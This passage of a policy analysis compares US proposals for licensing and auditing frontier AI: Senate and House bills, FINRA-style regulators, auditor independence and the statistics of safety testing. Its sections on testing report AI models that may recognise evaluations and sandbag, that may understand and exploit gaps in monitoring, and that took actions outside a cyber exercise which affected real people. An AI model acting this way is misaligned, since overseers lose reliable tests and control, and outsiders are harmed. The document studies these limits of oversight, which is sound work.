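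The Hawley–Blumenthal bill (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*) would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but could not block the model's release, however bad the report was. Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements, and set out options for handling superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The bill would mainly serve to gather evidence for a later licensing law, which is roughly the order Carpenter and Ezell recommend.

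Both Senate bills define deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a model internally, even for AI research, without triggering the ban.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for FAA-style rules in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that Anthropic had favoured transparency laws over stricter safety rules for developers because the dangers were not yet clear, so earlier rules might have missed them. He now wants compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. The essay outlines the design, and the framework Anthropic published alongside it gives more detail.

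| Question | 2024 model bill | S.5616 | Hawley–Blumenthal | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Monitoring from 10^24 FLOP; permits for "high-concern" systems | General-purpose or weapons-relevant models above 10^26 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Models above a compute threshold; no figure |
| What must they do? | Get four permits | Meet testing and security standards; submit an evaluation | Join federal testing | Undergo outside testing; protect weights; report incidents |
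| What test applies? | Scored criteria; no passing score | "Insufficiently mitigated" weapons or cyber risk; scoring guide due in a year | None | "Unacceptable risks" in four areas |
| Who judges? | New agency | Commerce Department office | Energy Department tests; nobody rules on the result | Agency or approved private testers; government decides on release |
| What can the judge order? | Refuse a permit or attach conditions | Prohibit deployment | Nothing based on test results | Block or reverse release |
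| What is the penalty? | Civil and criminal liability | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly defying a ban | At least $1 million a day | Not stated |
| When does it start, and who pays? | Application fees, amount unset | Office in 180 days, rules in a year; $50 million authorised | Programme in 90 days, ends after seven years; no funding specified | Not stated |

The bills set exact fines and office deadlines, which legislators know how to write, but none specifies how much risk is too much.

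### Objections and replies

Delay is the most common complaint. The writers Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now Institute quotes, call licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". Drugs are a discouraging precedent. Amodei says they typically take seven to eight years from entering the regulatory pipeline to approval, and he wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps discover. An AI licence would not need to take nearly that long, because regulators would not have to wait for patient outcomes. Salvador's design schedules most of the paperwork during training, and developers already spend time testing models before release.

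Disputes would take longer. Under S.5616, a developer that lost its first review could request a second and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The three stages could take up to 90 days each, about nine months in total. By then, at the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a competitor could train an equally good model with less than half the compute. This delay matters, but it would affect only models that officials consider too dangerous to release, so routine approvals are a better measure of whether the system is too slow.

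Critics also expect licensing to protect dominant companies. AI Now Institute, which is sympathetic to strong regulation, agrees that regulatory hurdles have reduced competition among drug companies. It adds that the FDA relies on industry fees to fund reviews and must account for its budget to the companies that pay them, which gives those companies influence over the agency. A high compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, but a well-funded newcomer training its first frontier model would face the full process without the compliance staff or experience of its larger rivals. Salvador mentions subsidies for smaller firms, and the 2024 model bill would reduce some fees, but neither measure would give a newcomer a track record.

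Under the model bill, officials would score an applicant's reputation. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the draft, objects that this would let them refuse a permit to someone they disliked, and gives Elon Musk as an example. A president could use the same discretion to punish a company for its politics or to reward a friend. Amodei's proposal calls for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions but doesn't explain how it would work. S.5616 requires the office to give reasons and allows an appeal, but the appeal goes to the Secretary of Commerce, another presidential appointee, so it would offer little protection if the pressure came from the White House. An independent board or a prompt court hearing would be better protection, though a judge would still need a standard to compare the decision with.

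Free speech is a separate legal problem. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 model bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need permission before speaking. Mowshowitz replied that libertarian groups say this about every such bill. Mark and Scher (2025) take the objection more seriously in *Governing AI R&D*, but conclude that a licence could probably survive it. They argue that the First Amendment is likely to protect algorithms but not model weights. Courts also allow some licensing schemes with adequate procedural safeguards. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

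The law is unsettled, though. In the 1990s, a researcher challenged a rule requiring a licence to export encryption software, which had stopped him from freely publishing his own program. A federal court agreed that the program was speech. The appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and the case ended before it reached the Supreme Court. Scher works at MIRI, which wants to restrict AI development, so other lawyers may be less optimistic about the government's chances.

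Mark and Scher see administrative law as the bigger obstacle. An agency can't stretch an old statute to cover a question this important, so Congress would have to grant the power explicitly. The agency would then have to make rules through procedures that are slow compared with AI progress, and developers might wait a long time to learn the technical requirements. Congress could avoid that wait by writing the requirements into the statute, but they would then go out of date.

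All of these objections are stronger if nobody has a reliable test. Officials must then rely on judgement, so their decisions take longer, favour applicants they know and are hard to challenge. Supporters of licensing reply that requiring licences would produce better tests. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the AI Now Institute project, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. It's a good argument, but the FDA could also draw on advances in pharmacology and statistics that scientists were making anyway. Salvador lists better evaluation methods among the prerequisites for an approval system.

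Officials can already check whether a developer has secured its model weights, run the tests it promised and reported its incidents. A licence could start with these conditions. Officials could then refuse a licence to a developer that failed any of them, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. This would catch careless developers, but a developer that met every condition could still release a dangerous model.

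## Could licensed auditors or an industry-funded body do the checking?

An agency that tested every frontier model itself would need experts whom the government has trouble hiring. Several proposals would therefore leave the testing to private bodies and have the government supervise them. Hadfield and Clark (2026) make the theoretical case for this in *Regulatory Markets*. They argue that legislatures and regulators can't turn legal goals into technical requirements fast enough, and that if industry writes the standards instead, companies make value judgements that elected governments should make. They propose that governments set the goals and license private regulators to work out how companies should meet them.

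The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, the IVOs, are close to this idea. Proposals modelled on FINRA would instead have a single body do all the checking.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license auditors

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license and oversee the IVOs, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Applicants would propose their own methods. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an applicant's plan would have to describe its benchmarks, its staff's qualifications, how it would keep up with new models and how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate.

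Making that second finding takes a lot of expertise. Regulatory markets face the same difficulty, as Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, because the government has to develop and run its own tests to know whether private auditors' results are valid. Licensing auditors would reduce the government's testing work but not eliminate it.

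Each of the largest developers would have to give its IVO access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including for models the developer uses only internally. The IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would make any recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

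If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours from that decision to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order. For less urgent problems, the developer could be fined for refusing access or skipping a report, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

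The bill also doesn't require an IVO to approve a model before release. A developer could release a new model the week after a report, and the IVO might not report on that model for almost six months. The IVO would have to report sooner if the new model invalidated its earlier conclusions or if the Under Secretary ordered an extra assessment.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on outdated methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a reason to report problems. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could work for years before anyone found out.

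Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and even then an IVO that had followed the rules would be immune. Without this protection, few auditors would apply, because claims after a single disaster could bankrupt any of them. The licence is therefore the main thing an IVO stands to lose, since the bill's verification section sets fines for developers but not for IVOs.

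The system would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If it then licensed the first IVO with capacity at the end of 2027, developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first reports might not arrive until mid-2029. If no IVO qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin.

### FINRA and the proposals modelled on it

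More than 3,000 US brokerage firms must belong to FINRA, which inspects them and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and then to a federal court. The SEC also reviews FINRA's rules. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Major changes go through public comment first and often take a few months. Industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget.

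Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed a similar system for AI in April 2026. Congress would create a supervising agency and require the largest developers to join a self-regulatory organisation. The agency would give this role to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that most leading developers already belong to. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scored above a set level on the Forum's test for biological risk would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the Forum could demand more safeguards or block the release. If the developer released the model without completing the process, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company.

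Compulsory membership is central to Thomas's argument. A company that spends more time on safety will release its models later, and it will lose customers unless its competitors have to spend that time too.

In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the structure and called it a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Google would start with yearly "procedural" audits, which check whether a developer followed its own published safety framework. Audits of the models themselves would come later, once there were agreed standards. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, a post introducing the paper, Walker (2026) calls the audits voluntary.

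Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator. According to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, the regulator would report to the SEC, but its funding and tests were unclear.

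Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, compared these plans at the end of July and revised his own.

| Proposal | Who would pay? | Who would supervise? | Would submission be compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | AI developers, through fees | A new federal agency | Yes, above set thresholds |
| Google, June | Industry | A department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Voluntary audits at first; audits of models could become compulsory |
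| Hassabis, July | Mostly industry | The federal government; no agency named | Voluntary, then compulsory once the tests prove effective |
| Bessent plan, July | Unclear | The SEC | Not reported |
| Thomas, July | Cloud and other compute providers, through a levy | An agency in the Commerce Department, built from part of CAISI | Yes |

Hassabis gives no date for the change from voluntary to compulsory testing and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Developers would have a reason to keep finding fault with the tests. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

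The SEC is also an odd choice of supervisor. It has more experience overseeing such bodies than any other agency, but Thomas notes that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats.

Thomas considers enforcement the least developed part of these plans, because they don't describe who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer contested a finding. His July version has separate enforcement staff and allows appeals to the body's board, the supervisor and then a federal court. The supervisor could also order the body to write a rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body failed. Without that power, the industry might produce one acceptable set of rules and then stop.

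The FINRA model has attracted people who oppose a federal licence. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has generally resisted technology regulation, said the idea had merit. But the administration hasn't committed to it. In September, Bessent told a House committee that large AI labs must not be allowed "regulatory capture", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The White House Accord of that month did not create a FINRA-style body.

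Any version also faces a constitutional challenge. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which litigates for free enterprise, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can't exercise government power unless the government has the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court applied this doctrine and found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body might likewise have to wait for its supervisor's review before shutting a developer out of the market.

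### Registered and embedded evaluators

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October 2026, puts fewer conditions on evaluators than the FRONTIER Act does. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, they would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Registration would let the government know who the evaluators are, while the FRONTIER Act's licence would also let it reject their methods in advance and remove those who performed badly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

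The Anthropic draft may be clearer about payment, though. It would let developers pay their evaluators only if the payment didn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act sets the same condition for the yearly compliance audits, but not for the IVOs, which make the more important judgement. It leaves the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest for Commerce to write later.

A different approach is to embed evaluators in the company, with access much like an employee's. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes this among its proposals for legislation. An embedded evaluator could hear that a test had gone badly or notice that a team had started using an unreleased model, while a visiting auditor would have to know what to ask for. Broadband Breakfast describes the FRONTIER Act as embedding evaluators too, but the July text gives them only "timely access upon request".

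Working inside a company can also make an evaluator less independent. Boeing employees carry out some certification work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays them. A House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors stationed at power plants, but it employs them itself and has traditionally limited how long they stay at one plant. An embedded AI evaluator would need similar protection, and who employs them probably matters more than where they work.

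### Who chooses and pays the checker?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could look for the least demanding IVO, since each would use its own methods. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the banks whose securities they rated. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

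The conflict of interest doesn't explain all of those errors. The agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, and might have done so no matter who paid them. But the two problems reinforce each other, because an evaluator without a reliable test can more easily resolve doubts in its client's favor.

Financial auditing has stricter rules and still has problems. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such work and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. In about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the PCAOB found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That figure probably overstates the problem, since inspectors deliberately pick many riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion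 can still be correct. Even so, finding these failures took a well-funded public inspector.

An IVO could depend on each client much more than Andersen depended on Enron, whose fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Only about five companies would probably have to hire an IVO, so an IVO with two clients might lose half its income by upsetting one of them.

FINRA-style bodies avoid this problem, because a member can't switch to another regulator. But the industry pays for the whole institution and helps to run it. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and critics still accuse it of leniency. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it applied the label to none, though SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought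 qualified.

An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, all with great political influence. Thomas accepts that this concentrates power but argues that a small membership is easier for the public and the supervising agency to watch. His July version would give independent governors a majority of two or three. It would also raise money from compute providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single developer could threaten the body's budget. This seems better than relying on fees from a handful of labs, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and would pay much of the levy.

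Nguyen and colleagues would go further and fund different functions from different sources. Only non-industry money would pay for writing the standards, while AI companies could fund shared testing equipment. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. They don't say where the non-industry money would come from.

### Access and qualified staff

An independent evaluator is of little use if the company controls what the evaluator sees. Nguyen and colleagues explain that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They recommend multi-year agreements that tie funding to access, including access to internal models, so that a company can't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

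The proposals differ a great deal on what auditors could see and who would receive their reports first. Google's proposal would give auditors a standard, predefined set of documents, such as model cards, which summarise a model's abilities and test results. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act could ask for anything reasonably necessary and would have to disclose any limits on its access. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have much less opportunity to soften the findings.

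Records could still be a weak point. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen. The bill requires developers to keep each assessment report and its supporting material for five years, but that doesn't help an IVO reconstruct a decision that the developer never recorded.

The access problem is partly technical, because a developer that sees an evaluator's questions can train its model to answer them. AVERI, an auditing group that Miles Brundage founded in January 2026 after leading policy research at OpenAI, has tried to solve this with Google. Google's researchers say the company can't see the test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance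 and argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information.

Few groups can do this work. Nguyen and colleagues say that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale, and that most of the necessary expertise is now in private companies. Demand will grow in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin for developers with revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether there are enough IVOs, but it provides no funding for them or their training.

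Strict independence rules could make the shortage worse, since many qualified people have worked for an AI company. The Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its original choice to lead CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic. A rule excluding everyone who has worked for an AI company would also exclude Brundage. A ban on current financial ties and a waiting period for former employees would exclude fewer people.

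### Speed, expertise and assignment

Supporters of private checking usually begin by arguing that it would be faster. A body like FINRA could update a benchmark immediately, without a government agency's slow rulemaking, and its supervisor could reverse the change later. This is a good argument for letting such a body choose the tests, but a weaker one for letting it set the acceptable level of risk, because it could relax a standard just as quickly.

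Expertise also costs money. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so CAISI's entire $10 million allocation would pay for about ten. He acknowledges that Congress could in theory let a government regulator pay those salaries and charge the industry for them. But he says Congress has never given a direct regulator both powers, though it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory bodies.

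The most promising answer to the conflict of interest is for the government to assign the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

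The experiment made several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much assigning auditors achieved by itself. The second team could also repeat the same reading at the same chimney, while AI evaluators have no equally reliable measurement to repeat. But nothing about frontier AI prevents the government from choosing the auditor or paying from a common fund.

The FRONTIER Act already contains part of this system. The Under Secretary could require a licensed IVO to do an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and could presumably choose a different IVO from the one the developer hired. Congress would need to add random assignment and a central fund.

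## What would a developer have to show, and can it be measured?

Almost every proposal for frontier AI calls for developers to test their models, but very few define a passing result. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act requires that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, but doesn't specify what test result would meet that standard.

Whether a model passes can depend almost entirely on the estimated probability of an accident. Suppose a model offers $5 billion in benefits, and the worst accident it could contribute to would kill a million people. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $130 million and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the loss is $13 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently say which probability is more accurate for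 a frontier model, so two competent examiners could reach opposite verdicts.

### From a standard to a test

An examiner would need at least five things before applying this standard. The table illustrates them for cyberattacks, using invented figures.

| What the examiner needs | Example | What the FRONTIER Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Someone with ordinary programming skills uses the model to break into a company's network | Broad categories, such as help with a cyber weapon |
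| Capability threshold | The model completes the whole intrusion without expert help | Each large developer identifies its own thresholds |
| Test | 50 simulated networks that the model has not seen before | Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods |
| Effort spent drawing out the model's ability | Safeguards off, good software tools, 10 attempts per network | Left to the IVO's plan and Commerce's later rules |
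| Pass rule | The model breaks into no more than two networks | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |

Researchers call the effort to draw out a model's abilities *elicitation*, and it can completely change a test's result. A model may fail a task when a tester simply asks for it, then succeed with better tools and more time. A developer that wants a low score can stop trying early, even though real attackers may try much harder.

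Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that test results can also change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions or reorder the possible answers. A law that requires only "a test for biological risk" would let each developer choose the format that suits it.

The bill helps define the comparison group. It counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and excludes information that people can find in similar form outside AI models. An examiner should therefore compare people who use the model with people who have a search engine and textbooks but no AI.

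It is weaker on thresholds. A developer could change them as long as it published a justification within 30 days of any major change to its framework. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Both changes may be justified, but a threshold that a company can move is a poor basis for a legal limit.

### What 300 clean trials prove

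Suppose an examiner tries 300 times to make a model do something forbidden, and it refuses every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. The examiner then finds the failure rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a model completes 300 trials without failing, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if the model never fails, or about 47,000 if it fails once.

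Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, a model that received a million such requests a day would fail on about 100 of them. A person who made 1,000 independent attempts would have nearly a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

These bounds hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of the same question are closer to one trial than to 300. Attackers also look for the unusual request that works and then share it, so their requests aren't a random sample.

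A harder problem is that the model may recognise the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may notice evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. They could also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities. Running more trials doesn't solve this, because if the model recognises all 30,000, the examiner has precisely measured only how it behaves when tested.

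### OpenAI's blueprint and its missing parts

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would make testing compulsory. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but developers would decide whether to release them. If CAISI missed its deadline for a model, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release it without penalty.

The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's blueprint line by line and found that it doesn't define its central terms, including "severe risk", on which the evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend. The blueprint would also require companies to track "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, although researchers have no agreed way to measure it. CAISI would develop the measurements later, with the companies they would apply to.

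Definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act does better because it lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", including theft of a model's weights. But it doesn't define one of the four, "loss of control".

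The institute's most serious criticism is that the requirement would be weakest when several companies released models at once, because CAISI would then be most likely to miss the deadline. The American AI Security Act has the same weakness, since developers could deploy if the NSA's review ran late.

OpenAI anticipated part of this criticism. Its blueprint would make evaluations compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and would add new responsibilities gradually. But it doesn't say who would decide that CAISI was ready, so a company that disliked the tests could argue for years that the agency needed more time.

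### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

The code is much more specific than the FRONTIER Act about how to test. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research is not listed separately. Tests must measure what they are meant to measure, provide evidence about behaviour outside the test, and give results that others can reproduce. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic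 attacker would, and must guard against sandbagging. The code also calls for qualified teams with enough computing power. It requires independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches and can't find anyone qualified.

The code lets each company decide what counts as passing. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk, which must be measurable, and decides which are acceptable, with a safety margin. It then explains its decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can use the code's wording to challenge a careless test, but it would find it much harder to challenge a company that tests carefully and then judges the results leniently.

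### How good are current tests?

**Cyber tests** are the most mature because their results are usually easy to check. In a typical exercise, the model succeeds only if it retrieves a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

A realistic cyber test can be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This rate doesn't estimate how often the model would do this with its normal safeguards on.

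The UK institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests, and Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that used it. These precautions are sensible, but they make the tests less realistic. A law that required both realism and containment would have to specify which takes priority.

**Biology.** Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a real bioweapon, so researchers use substitutes, such as written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. The best are "uplift" trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Dario Amodei cites "concerning results" from such trials in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

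Uplift trials are slow and expensive. If 10% of people can complete a task without the model, researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. They would need to repeat the trial for each major model, and by the time they finished, the developer might have released a better one.

Safeguards are easier to inspect. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous content. According to Amodei, a classifier that misses almost no misuse will also block many legitimate biologists, so someone has to choose between the two errors. Classifiers can also fail for ordinary reasons. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one classifier that the company had not noticed earlier. An inspector could look for that kind of failure without estimating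 anyone's chance of making a weapon.

**Loss of control** is much harder to assess, because the examiner has to judge what a model might do as well as what it can do. In its August report, Anthropic doesn't rely on a single test. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment (pursuing aims the developer did not intend) is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Anthropic rates the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. An IVO would have to find a way to weigh that qualitative rating against the model's benefits.

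METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. As models improve, limited ability will no longer be a reason to think them safe.

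The review was itself limited because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

Monitoring may also be less reliable than it appears. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that its models may understand its monitoring better than researchers believe. If so, there is less reason to be confident that the models can't exploit gaps in it. A rule requiring developers to monitor their models could therefore achieve less than it seemed to, even if everyone obeyed it.

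The timing of the assessment also matters. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot covering AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising for misalignment than judging one model at its public release. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports, which cover internal use, look better designed in this respect than a single test before release.

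**Automated research.** Existing tests of whether models can automate research are largely no longer useful, because the best models score near the top. Anthropic's February 2026 report therefore based its finding of very low risk mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey did not adequately support this conclusion.

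METR later got much better evidence. Anthropic gave it internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

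So outsiders can learn a lot about automated research if a company opens its records. But if a law imposed new duties once the pace of progress had doubled, METR's range would not settle whether Anthropic had reached that point. Anthropic also redacted some details, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress.

### Could CAISI run the tests?

CAISI's roughly 40 evaluations give it more experience than its size suggests. Developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards before CAISI tests it, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards protect the released version.

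Money is a constraint. CAISI's $10 million budget has stayed the same for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If CAISI spent it all on testing 15 models a year, in line with Kumar and Manning's forecast, it would have about $670,000 for each and nothing left for research into better tests. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would require.

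Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, and that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that the larger institute finds more vulnerabilities, but CAISI may have found problems that it couldn't disclose.

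More money wouldn't make CAISI independent. It stopped publishing its assessments in June because administration officials told it to, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Scientists can't check or improve a test they aren't allowed to see, and a developer would have good reason to suspect that an unfavourable result was politically motivated.

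Other countries have a similar gap between institutions and tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference in Beijing, assessed 24 countries. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance.

### What a law could require now

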